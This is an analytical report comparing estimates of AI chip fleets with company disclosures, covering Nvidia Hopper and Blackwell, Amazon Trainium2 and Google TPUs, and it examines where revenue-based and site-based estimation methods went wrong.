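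For 2024, it took only the proportions between customers from Omdia's figures, and scaled them so that the five largest American buyers made up 45% of Nvidia's total revenue. The results are close to a separate estimate by Bloomberg's analysts: 18% against 19% for Microsoft, 8.4% against 9.3% for Meta, 7.4% against 7.5% for Amazon and 6.3% against 5.6% for Google. Omdia's proportions therefore seem more reliable than its chip counts, which appear too low when compared with Nvidia's chart.

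A customer breakdown like Omdia's mainly provides a minimum for the world fleet. If it is right, twelve customers bought at least two million Hopper chips in 2024, but estimating everyone else's purchases requires another source. It also covers only one year's purchases, so it omits the chips those customers already had.

A list of buyers doesn't show who uses the chips. Heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* notes that outsiders don't know how many of Microsoft's 485,000 accelerators were for OpenAI. Adding a separate estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity to Microsoft's purchases would count those chips twice.

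## Nvidia's October 2025 disclosure as a test of revenue-based estimates

Nvidia's March 2025 chart covered only four customers. On 28 October 2025, Huang gave totals for whole generations of chips, which allows a test of the overall count. He put shipments outside China at 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. As in March, he counted each Blackwell die as a GPU, so the 6 million Blackwell GPUs are 3 million two-die packages. For the same period, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, about 8% above Huang's figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

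### How the model turns revenue into chips

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported compute revenue, which came to $252 billion between February 2023 and October 2025. It removes a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip types using executives' comments on earnings calls, and divides each part by a price range:

units of a chip type = compute revenue × hardware share × chip type's share of sales ÷ average price

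According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was $39 billion, including $5 billion for networking, and Blackwell contributed nearly 70% of the remaining $34 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, Blackwell chips brought in about $23 billion. Most buyers chose the GB200, which pairs two Blackwell packages with a CPU, and Epoch AI's price range for it is $33,000 to $42,000 per package. The result is 550,000 to 700,000 packages, with a central estimate of about 620,000.

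The model repeats this for every quarter. Nvidia's comments are more precise for some quarters than for others. For instance, it reported $11 billion in Blackwell sales for the quarter to January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But it has never separated H200 sales from H100 sales, so Epoch AI counts the two together.

### What Huang counted

In the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Huang said that each Blackwell package contains two GPUs, which confirms the unit. But halving the Blackwell figure assumes that every package holds two dies, and SemiAnalysis described a B300 server design with 16 single-die packages. If Nvidia sold many of those servers, 6 million dies would mean more than 3 million packages, and Epoch AI's count would be further off.

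Many readers would have missed the conversion. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated CNBC's figure of 6 million Blackwell "units", and Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, reported 6 million GPUs. Anyone who took these for packages would overestimate both the number of Blackwells and the electricity they need by a factor of two.

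Huang's forecast of 20 million GPUs through 2026, which covers Blackwell and the first chips of the next generation, Rubin, has the same problem. TipRanks quotes Rakers, the Wells Fargo analyst, describing it as demand for 20 million graphics processing units. The forecast amounts to 10 million packages, which is 2.5 times Hopper's total rather than five times.

Nvidia has switched back and forth between the two ways of counting. On the May 2025 call, it equated 1,000 racks with 72,000 Blackwell GPUs, which is a count of packages. In October it called the Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, but by the March 2026 keynote (Nvidia, 2026) it had renamed the rack NVL72, after its 72 packages. Anyone using a future unit count from Nvidia will also need to check whether it refers to packages or dies.

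The figures' geographic coverage is less clear. Huang first said they left out "China and Asia" and were "just the West", then said only that they excluded China. Epoch AI assumes that only China is missing. If the rest of Asia is missing too, Nvidia's sales outside China were higher than the slide shows. Epoch AI's Hopper count could then be correct, but its Blackwell count would be even further below the true number.

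H20s sold outside China matter much less. On the August 2025 call, as transcribed by AlphaStreet, Nvidia reported selling about $650 million of them to one customer. At the price Epoch AI uses, that is about 57,000 chips, or 1.4% of the Hopper total if Huang included them. Neither the disclosure nor Epoch AI's estimate includes chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold.

### How close the estimates came

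The table uses the counts that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, added up to 26 October 2025, two days before Huang spoke.

| | Disclosed | Epoch AI's median | Sum of 5th to sum of 95th percentiles | Difference from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.31 million | 3.64–5.09 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | 2.17–2.97 million | −15% |
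| Both | 7 million | 6.85 million | 5.81–8.06 million | −2% |

The disclosed Blackwell total is just above the estimated range, even though adding up the percentiles for each quarter makes that range too wide. If Huang rounded to the nearest million dies, the true number could be as low as 5.5 million, or 2.75 million packages, which would be inside the range but still 8% above Epoch AI's median. But Epoch AI thinks the chief executive of a public company is more likely to round down than up.

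The model's total for both generations is only 2% low, because the two errors partly cancel. They cancel less in terms of computing power, because each Blackwell package counts as about 2.5 H100e. The disclosure implies 11.6 million H100e, and the model gives 10.7 million, which is 7% less.

### Hopper: $25,000 or $30,000 each

Huang also said that Hopper had brought in $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per chip for 4 million chips. But Epoch AI gets about $126 billion by multiplying Nvidia's compute revenue in each quarter by Hopper's estimated share. That revenue would represent 5 million chips at $25,000 each, which is too many to round to 4 million, but 4.2 million at $30,000 each.

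The model's own total is slightly higher, at 4.3 million, because its average price is lower than $30,000:

| Year | H100s and H200s | Central price | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,000 | $29,600 | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | 889,000 | $30,700 | $27.3 billion |
| 2024 | 2.67 million | $28,200 | $75.3 billion |
| 2025, to October | 707,000 | $25,600 | $18.1 billion |
| Total | 4.31 million | $28,300 | $121.9 billion |

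Most of the difference between $121.9 billion and $126 billion is the few percent that Epoch AI removes for software and cloud services.

Rounding easily explains the Hopper unit count, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million. It explains the revenue less well, because $126 billion becomes $100 billion only if Huang rounded to the nearest hundred billion. He may have done so to compare it with a $500 billion forecast for Blackwell and Rubin. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, Nvidia later clarified that the $500 billion included networking. If the $100 billion did too, the mismatch is larger, because adding networking would raise Epoch AI's figure to around $150 billion. The $25,000 average is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the unit count is the better test.

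Some of the extra revenue comes from other server components, which Nvidia's compute revenue includes because it sells some GPUs inside complete servers. One estimate from 2023 put these servers at 20% of data-centre revenue, and one cost breakdown priced an H100 server 38% above its eight GPUs. Together these suggest that the other components made up about 5.5% of revenue, or $7 billion of the $126 billion. Epoch AI points out, however, that Huang's $100 billion should arguably include these components too.

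Cheaper data-centre cards, which Epoch AI leaves out, could explain more of the gap in units. Allowing for the L40 alone would lower Epoch AI's Hopper estimate by at most about 100,000. If all the cheaper cards in TechInsights' count for 2023 sold for $2,500 on average, they brought in $6.6 billion, enough to lower the estimate by about 215,000. That is most of the 300,000 by which the estimate exceeds the disclosure, but $6.6 billion is only a quarter of the $26 billion gap in revenue.

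### How the disclosure entered the Hopper estimate

Epoch AI's Hopper estimate closely matches Nvidia's disclosure partly because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions. In its changelog entry for 29 January 2026, Epoch AI reported a bug in its Nvidia code, which had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Lower prices imply more chips, so the fix raised the Hopper count, apparently above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the cumulative count almost to where it had been before the fix.

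Its notes on the price ranges for both years cite possible server revenue and Huang's count as reasons for the increase. The current ranges are $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

Most of the price reports that Epoch AI collected for those years are lower. SemiAnalysis listed $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200 in 2024, and that September the Financial Times quoted it as saying that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that an entire H100 server cost the largest cloud companies $190,000, or less than $24,000 per GPU, including the server's other components.

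If the price in 2024 and 2025 had been $24,000, the revenue in the table above would represent 4.8 million Hoppers, 20% more than Nvidia disclosed. This is a rough calculation, and the changelog doesn't give the number that Epoch AI's corrected code produced. But it shows that a model built only on the published prices could have been off by much more than 8%.

Some independent evidence supports a higher price. The H200 has 61 GB more memory than the H100, which adds about $1,000 to its production cost and, at Nvidia's usual profit margin, about $4,000 to its price. If half the Hoppers sold in those two years were H200s, the average price would rise from $24,000 to $26,000. The count would still be 4.5 million, so the H200 justifies only part of the increase.

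Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, partly because Nvidia's disclosures corroborate them. For Hopper, this corroboration is partly circular. If Huang's figure of 4 million were too low because it left out some countries, Epoch AI's prices would be too high and its count too low, but its count would still match Huang's.

The adjusted model is still useful for dividing the Hopper total among quarters, because the pattern over time comes mainly from Nvidia's reported revenue. But the disclosure doesn't test Epoch AI's counts for the A100 or for the Chinese versions, which Huang left out.

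### Why the Blackwell count is low

Blackwell is a fairer test, because Epoch AI doesn't appear to have adjusted its Blackwell prices to match the disclosure. But it knew the disclosed number when it produced these counts, so even this wasn't a blind prediction.

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million packages, at its central prices of $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300, corresponds to $99.5 billion of revenue, or about $39,000 per package. If Nvidia sold 3 million packages for the same revenue, the average price was about $33,000. If the total was 3 million, either prices were lower than Epoch AI assumed or Blackwell brought in more revenue.

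The published prices are consistent with a considerably lower average. They are mostly for the NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell packages. For the GB200 version, Epoch AI cites estimates of $2.6 million from HSBC and $3.2 million to $3.5 million from SemiAnalysis. The rack also contains networking equipment, so part of its price doesn't count as compute revenue. Epoch AI uses 18%, networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter, as a rough upper limit on that part.

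The next table divides the same $99.5 billion by each firm's price. It assumes that the newer GB300 costs 15% more than the GB200, as HSBC's figures imply.

| Source of price | GB200 price per package, in a rack | Packages, full rack price | Packages, after removing 18% for networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | $36,000 | 2.6 million | 3.2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | $44,000–49,000 | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |

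HSBC's price fits the disclosure if networking made up about 13% of the rack price. SemiAnalysis' price gives too few packages even if networking made up 18%. That price could still be what buyers paid, but it is too high to divide into Nvidia's compute revenue, because other companies assemble many of the racks and keep the revenue from some of the components.

Cheaper versions of Blackwell would also raise the count. Epoch AI prices every package as part of a GB200 or GB300, but Nvidia also sells the B200 on its own and in eight-GPU servers. Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI calculates a price of $25,000 to $32,000 from a production cost of about $6,400 and a profit margin of 75% to 80%. If a standalone B200 sold for $30,000, these chips would need to be about 65% of all Blackwells to explain the whole gap, which is hard to reconcile with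 the evidence that most buyers chose the NVL72. A 20% share is more plausible and would close about a quarter of the gap.

Epoch AI also suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would explain why one count is high and the other low. Moving 5% of compute revenue from Hopper to Blackwell between February and October 2025 would remove about 217,000 Hoppers but add only 142,000 Blackwells, because Blackwells cost more. These changes would account for most of the Hopper excess and just under a third of the Blackwell shortfall. A much larger shift would contradict Nvidia's account, including its August 2025 statement that shipments of H100s and H200s had risen that quarter.

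These explanations work better together. With the 5% shift, Blackwell revenue would be about $105 billion, which would pay for 3 million packages at $35,000 each. That price is within Epoch AI's range for the GB200 but below its $38,000 to $49,000 range for the GB300. The most likely explanation is therefore that Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are somewhat too high, with a smaller error in the split between generations.

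Rack deliveries can be used to check the estimate without relying on prices. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia delivered over 1,000 racks a week in the quarter to July 2025. At 72 packages per rack, 1,000 racks a week for thirteen weeks would be 936,000 packages, compared with about 660,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. This also suggests that Epoch AI's count is low, but Nvidia probably didn't sustain that rate for the whole quarter. If it had, its revenue after allowing for Hopper and H20 sales would imply a price of only $27,000 to $29,000 per package, less than HSBC's estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 for a GB200 package outside a rack.

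VectorShift's summary of the May 2025 call gives a much higher rate of nearly 1,000 racks a week for each major cloud company. Epoch AI interprets this as the total for all of them, and the October disclosure supports that reading. Four companies installing 1,000 racks a week each would have needed 3.7 million packages in a quarter, more than Nvidia had shipped to all customers by October.

Forecasts by banks and brokers add little to the test. Zafar's *NVIDIA's Latest AI GPU Systems Expected To Grow Shipments By 300%* reports a brokerage estimate that shipments of GB300 systems would grow by 300% in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's count of B300s rose by about 150% that quarter, but the total can't be calculated from a growth rate without a starting number. The same article gives a forecast of up to 60,000 racks for 2026, or 4.3 million packages. That would fit within the 7 million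 packages left in Huang's forecast after October 2025, but this only compares one forecast with another.

### Nvidia's statements since October 2025

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published another cumulative unit count. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated the forecast only in dollars, putting Blackwell and Rubin revenue at $500 billion from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. In March 2026 Huang raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027.

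The original forecast still gives a rough way to convert later revenue into chips. It implied $500 billion from 10 million packages, or $50,000 each including networking. If networking made up the same share of Blackwell sales as of Nvidia's total data-centre revenue, the first 3 million packages had brought in about $118 billion, or about $39,000 each. The other 7 million would then have to bring in $382 billion, or about $55,000 each.

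Zuhair reports that Nvidia had shipped 30% of the forecast total by October 2025. This must refer to units, since it matches 6 million out of 20 million dies. If it referred to revenue, 30% of $500 billion would be $150 billion, which is more than Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue from February to October 2025 plus the $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the previous quarter. The price therefore can't be calculated from the share already shipped.

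Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, which is about 2 million packages at $55,000 each. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) attributes $20 billion of Nvidia's revenue to the new Rubin systems, or about 360,000 packages at the same price. Both package counts are probably too high, because Rubin is likely to cost more than Blackwell and data-centre revenue now also includes ordinary processors sold separately, which are not accelerators.

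The largest unit figure since then is Amazon's order for 3 million Nvidia chips. TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) reports that deliveries will run through 2028 and include Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips. Each chip should be counted as an existing accelerator only after Nvidia delivers it.

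## Amazon's Trainium2: a site-based estimate that was 1.8 times too high

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had no Trainium sales revenue to work from, so it counted the chips at two large data centres and divided by the share of the fleet it assumed was there. On 5 February, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million.

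The two sites are in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi. Both belong to Project Rainier, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, its largest Trainium customer. Each Trainium2 counts as about 0.67 H100e, so cutting the estimate by 1.1 million chips lowered Epoch AI's world total by about 740,000 H100e, or a few percent.

### From two sites to 2.5 million chips

For Epoch AI's January estimate, You et al. used satellite images and Amazon's statements to count the chips at each site. They estimated that the two sites had a combined 750,000 Trainium2s in June 2025. They expected New Carlisle alone to have one million by 9 January 2026, and added about 300,000 for Canton, a figure from June 2025. Nobody had confirmed that a million chips were running at New Carlisle, but You et al. thought Amazon had very likely at least acquired that many.

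They then needed to know how much of the fleet was somewhere else. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly from before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Amazon also used some of the chips for its own services. On the other hand, SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the only large outside user of Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had also grown 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after the sites came online. You and colleagues settled on a range of 2 to 3 million chips, with the two sites holding about half of the fleet:

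1.3 million ÷ 52% = 2.5 million

Epoch AI's accompanying data table gives percentiles for most other chips but not for Trainium2. In a note, Epoch AI says only that it was "relatively confident" that more than 2 million shipped in 2024 and 2025. That would require the two sites to hold less than 65% of the fleet, which the evidence didn't establish. If they held 85% of Anthropic's chips, Anthropic had 1.53 million in total. Everyone else would have needed another 470,000 to bring the fleet to 2 million, but no source gave a count of those chips.

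If anything, the revenue growth suggested a share above one half. A 150% increase means 60% of the third quarter's revenue was new since the second quarter, and New Carlisle kept growing after that.

Nobody could have spotted the error from Amazon's spending either. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so an extra 1.1 million chips would have cost $4.4 billion, only 2% of the $215 billion Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2024 and 2025.

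### What "landed" means

Amazon (2026) published the count in a list of highlights with its fourth-quarter results. On the earnings call, Amazon put it at "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. So the true number was probably between 1.4 and 1.5 million.

Epoch AI notes that Amazon also called Trainium2 "fully subscribed", which suggests that the "landed" chips were already running and not just delivered. If so, the number delivered was higher than 1.4 million.

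The date of Amazon's figure creates an error in the other direction. Amazon gave the figure outside its quarterly financial results, so it probably describes the fleet on 5 February rather than 31 December. In its revised timeline, Epoch AI estimates that about 650,000 Trainium2s arrived in the second half of 2025. At that rate, about 130,000 would have arrived in the 36 days between the two dates, which would put the year-end total near 1.3 million. Epoch AI treats the two errors as roughly cancelling and keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate for the end of 2025, with a suggested error of perhaps 10%.

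Neither effect is nearly large enough to make the January estimate right. Both numbers could be right only if 1.1 million chips had been delivered but were not yet running, which is almost six months of deliveries at the rate Epoch AI assumed in January.

### Where the error lay

Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for the two sites to about 1.03 million Trainium2s in late December 2025, with about 714,000 at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Canton. Amazon's total of 1.4 million then implies that the two sites held about 74% of the fleet. The January estimate therefore used a site count that was 26% too high and a share that was too low.

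| Share of the fleet at the two sites | Fleet if the sites held 1.3 million | Fleet if the sites held 1.03 million |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (January estimate) | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 58% (midpoints of Epoch AI's revised shares) | 2.2 million | 1.8 million |
| 74% (implied by the disclosure) | 1.8 million | 1.4 million |

On these figures, the share was the larger error. Correcting it alone would have left the estimate at 1.8 million, compared with 2.0 million if only the site count were corrected.

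The site count would have made the estimate too high with any plausible share for Anthropic, though. Even if Anthropic had used every Trainium2 in existence, 1.3 million chips at the two sites and the other 15% of its capacity elsewhere would make 1.53 million, which is more than Amazon disclosed.

All of the reduction in the site count came from New Carlisle. You and colleagues had treated Amazon's target of one million chips by the end of 2025 as support for their New Carlisle figure, but press reports differ on what the target covered. According to Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?*, Anthropic had agreed to use one million Trainium2s by then, which could include chips at any site. Futurum Group's *Amazon Q3 FY 2025 Earnings* describes the Rainier cluster as growing to one million. If Technology Magazine is right, the January estimate placed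 more chips at two sites than Anthropic planned to use in total.

### Reworking the estimate with revised shares

Epoch AI has also published a reworked version of the site-based estimate, which splits the share into two parts:

fleet = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI estimates that the sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s was 60% to 90%, though it calls the second range a "rough guess". Multiplying the midpoints puts 58% of all Trainium2s at the sites, which implies a total of 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

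The disclosed total is near the bottom of that interval, and the median is still 36% too high. To get 1.4 million from the revised site count, both shares have to be close to their upper limits, for example 85% and 87%.

The interval is wide mainly because the shares are uncertain. With the site count fixed at 1.03 million, the lowest pair of shares (42% of the fleet) gives 2.5 million chips and the highest pair (77%) gives 1.4 million. Better satellite images would therefore have narrowed the interval only slightly.

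The implied share of 74% is uncertain too, because the chip counts for the two sites are estimates. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 500,000 to 1 million chips for New Carlisle and 190,000 to 540,000 for Canton. The lower ends add up to 49% of Amazon's total, and the upper ends add up to more than that total.

Two other figures suggest that even the revised site count may be too high. The first is in the same list of highlights as the 1.4 million, where Amazon says Project Rainier has more than 500,000 Trainium2s. Epoch AI says that Amazon often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle has 500,000 chips and Canton has 320,000, the two sites hold 59% of the fleet. In that case, the January share was nearly right, and most of the error was in the site count. But Amazon gave almost the same number in October 2025, so it may not have updated the figure since then.

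The second is Epoch AI's own revised timeline:

| Trainium2s delivered | January 2026 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.15 million | 650,000 |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

In the revised column, Amazon had received 750,000 chips by mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites alone held that many at the time, which would leave none for Amazon's own services or for Anthropic's earlier capacity. Either more chips arrived before July than the timeline assumes, or the sites had fewer than 750,000.

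### Estimates made by other routes

Morgan Stanley came much closer, a year before the disclosure. In February 2025 it used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that about 1.1 million Trainium2s and 180,000 newer Trainium3s would be made that year. A SemiAnalysis chart shows about four times as many Trainium2s made in 2025 as in 2024, which implies that roughly 80% of Amazon's 1.4 million, or 1.12 million, were made in 2025. Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast is within 2% of that. In January 2026, You et al. thought the forecast looked like an underestimate.

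A single close forecast is weak evidence for the method behind it. This one is the product of several private inputs, including TSMC's capacity and Amazon's share of it, and errors in those inputs can cancel out. If the capacity was 20% too high and the share 17% too low, the result would still be almost exactly right. The forecast also counts chips as they leave packaging, while Amazon counted them once they had landed, which happens some time later.

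The match also depends on what happened to the wafers meant for Trainium3. If TSMC used them for Trainium2 instead, the same forecast implies 1.4 million Trainium2s for 2025 alone. Adding 280,000 from 2024 gives about 1.7 million, 20% above the disclosure. CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* reports that Amazon said in February 2026 it had "just started shipping" Trainium3, so it may well have needed fewer of them than Morgan Stanley expected. Whether TSMC reassigned any wafers is not public. A better test would be to compare many of Morgan Stanley's forecasts, for different chips and years, with later disclosures.

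The SemiAnalysis chart can't be used to check the total number of Trainium2s, because only its proportions are public. In the chart, 2024 accounts for 20% of all Trainium2s, which is 500,000 chips if the total is 2.5 million and 280,000 if it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI used the chart to divide up both the incorrect estimate of 2.5 million and the correct one of 1.4 million.

Omdia's figure of 1.3 million Amazon chips deployed in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. It includes Amazon's older AI chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia. If about 300,000 of the chips were Trainium2s, the other million were older models. But in the SemiAnalysis chart, production of older models in 2024 is only about 14% of total Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025, which would be about 200,000 chips.

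Splitting Omdia's total differently between older chips and Trainium2s doesn't resolve the discrepancy. If only 200,000 were older chips, Amazon would have had to deploy 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2024, even though it introduced the chip that December. That would leave only 300,000 for 2025, when Amazon was filling the two Rainier sites. Some of the chips that Omdia counted as deployed in 2024 may have been made in 2023, which the chart wouldn't show, but there is no evidence that 800,000 of them were.

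Epoch AI's current range for the older chips is 200,000 to 1 million. That gap of 800,000 chips matters a great deal in a count of units, since it is more than half the size of the Trainium2 fleet. It matters much less in computing power, because Epoch AI's January table lists the older chips at about 0.19 H100e each. At that rate, 800,000 of them come to about 150,000 H100e, compared with 940,000 H100e for 1.4 million Trainium2s.

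### Amazon's statements since February 2026

Amazon doesn't appear to have published another count for Trainium2 alone, and it hasn't published one for Trainium3. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its revised estimate for lack of evidence, so Epoch AI's Trainium total is probably somewhat low.

Amazon's figures support the lower count. In April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months and that more than half were Trainium. If deliveries continued into 2026 at the pace of late 2025, Epoch AI's revised timeline gives about 1.2 million Trainium chips for the 12 months to March, or 57% of Amazon's total. The January timeline would give about 2.15 million, roughly Amazon's entire total, even though Amazon was also installing Nvidia GPUs.

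The same release gives Amazon's new Trainium commitments in gigawatts rather than chips. They are about two gigawatts for OpenAI, starting in 2027, and up to five for Anthropic.

*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the October 2026 earnings call that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the April figure, and it again appears to cover all makes. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. At the October rate, Amazon would also install about 1.25 million other chips a year, most of them presumably Trainium. But the rate may well rise, since Amazon expects its capital spending to reach $220 billion in 2026, up from $128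 billion in 2025.

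## Google's TPUs: estimating a chip whose maker publishes no count

Google doesn't appear to have published a count of its TPUs, so nobody has been able to correct the estimates the way Amazon's disclosure corrected those for Trainium2. Estimates for 2024 range from 1.5 million to 2.8 million chips. The uncertainty matters because Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

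### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

Broadcom does the physical design of Google's TPUs, orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI revenue:

TPUs = (Broadcom's AI revenue − networking − other customers' chips) ÷ average price of a TPU

In fiscal 2024, which ran from about November 2023 to October 2024, Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion. Its executives have said that custom chips make up 65% to 70% of AI revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Broadcom's other main custom-chip customer that year was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with the company. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. If some of Meta's spending was on networking equipment, Google's spending on chips was up to 14% higher than this.

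For the price, Epoch AI estimates what each model costs Broadcom to make, including the logic die, memory, packaging, assembly and testing, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The table shows Epoch AI's results for the four most recent models it covers.

| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100e per chip |
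|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.3 |

The last step is to guess how many of each model Broadcom made. Epoch AI's quarterly medians imply that nearly three-quarters of the TPUs in fiscal 2024 were v5es, a small chip for running models, and 22% were v5ps, a larger chip for training them. The average price was therefore about $3,500:

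$7.25 billion ÷ $3,500 = 2.1 million TPUs

For calendar 2024, the quarterly medians add up to slightly more, 2.19 million, because production was growing.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | TPUs in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's spending | $7 billion to $7.5 billion | 2.0–2.1 million |
| v5p's share of units | 40% to 10% | 1.8–2.3 million |
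| Production costs | all at the top or all at the bottom of their ranges | 1.8–2.4 million |
| Broadcom's margin | 65% to 50% | 1.7–2.4 million |

Broadcom's margin changes the count the most. Production costs matter almost as much, but only if Epoch AI's cost estimates are too high for every model or too low for every model. The range for v5p is illustrative. Epoch AI says there is little public information on the mix of models, and it relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. The same money would have bought 2.7 million chips if all were v5es, or 1.2 million if all were v5ps.

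Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion of the roughly $13 billion in custom-chip revenue in 2025. As one check, it scales up the 2024 figure by the growth in Google's capital spending, about 75%, which gives $12 billion to $13 billion. At the top of that range, Google would account for all the revenue and Meta for none. Other analysts estimate $11 billion to $13 billion.

### Broadcom's margin and the price of a v7

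Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, which were then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently said that custom chips earned lower margins than that. UBS estimated their margin at 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that margins were 45% to 50%, and said margins on AI chips would be fairly consistent with those in the rest of the semiconductor business, which were 68% that quarter. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%.

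None of these statements gives a margin for TPUs alone, and Tan was speaking to investors, who prefer high margins. The estimate for fiscal 2024 would fall from 2.6 million TPUs at a 45% margin to 1.2 million at a 75% margin.

The highest estimate of the v7's price is more than 50% above the lowest. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, though its prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e are all close to Epoch AI's. The Information reported $12,000, which is also Epoch AI's median, and another analyst estimated $13,000. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) gives a range of $10,500 to $15,000 for TPUs.

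The $8,000 price is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of production costs, because it would leave Broadcom a margin of only 31% to 43%, lower than the figures Tan rejected. Either the v7 costs less to make than Epoch AI estimates, or the $8,000 figure is too low.

The disagreement over the v7's price hardly affects counts up to late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom had made only about 80,000 v7s by 2 November, and the same money would have bought about 118,000 at $8,000 each. The price matters far more once the v7 becomes the main product. $10 billion buys 1.25 million chips at $8,000 each, 830,000 at $12,000 and 770,000 at $13,000.

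Some much higher prices in the press are for whole systems. *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张* (from the Chinese financial site 金融界, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley note on reports that Google had agreed to supply about a million TPUs for about $35 billion. That is about $35,000 per TPU, but it appears to include the racks, the rest of the system and Google's profit. Dividing Broadcom's chip revenue by that price would undercount the chips by about two-thirds.

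### Four counts for 2024

| Estimator | TPUs in 2024 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | about 1.5 million | chips deployed |
| Epoch AI | 2.19 million | chips made |
| DIGITIMES | 2.55 million | forecast shipments |
| GF Securities | 2.76 million | shipments |

Omdia's figure, like its Hopper counts, comes from a Financial Times article reproduced by Today in the Markets. The DIGITIMES figure is 74% of the 3.45 million custom accelerators that Weng forecasts in *Google TPUs to achieve over 70% share*. Duprey (2026) reports the GF Securities figure in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*. All four figures are between 1.44 million, the sum of Epoch AI's 5th percentiles for the year, and 3.10 million, the sum of its 95th percentiles.

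Omdia had estimated that Google would spend about $6 billion on TPUs in 2024. If that paid for the 1.5 million chips, they cost $4,000 each. Epoch AI's table puts Google's spending at $7.9 billion and the average price at about $3,600 per chip, so higher spending explains roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two counts and the lower price explains the rest.

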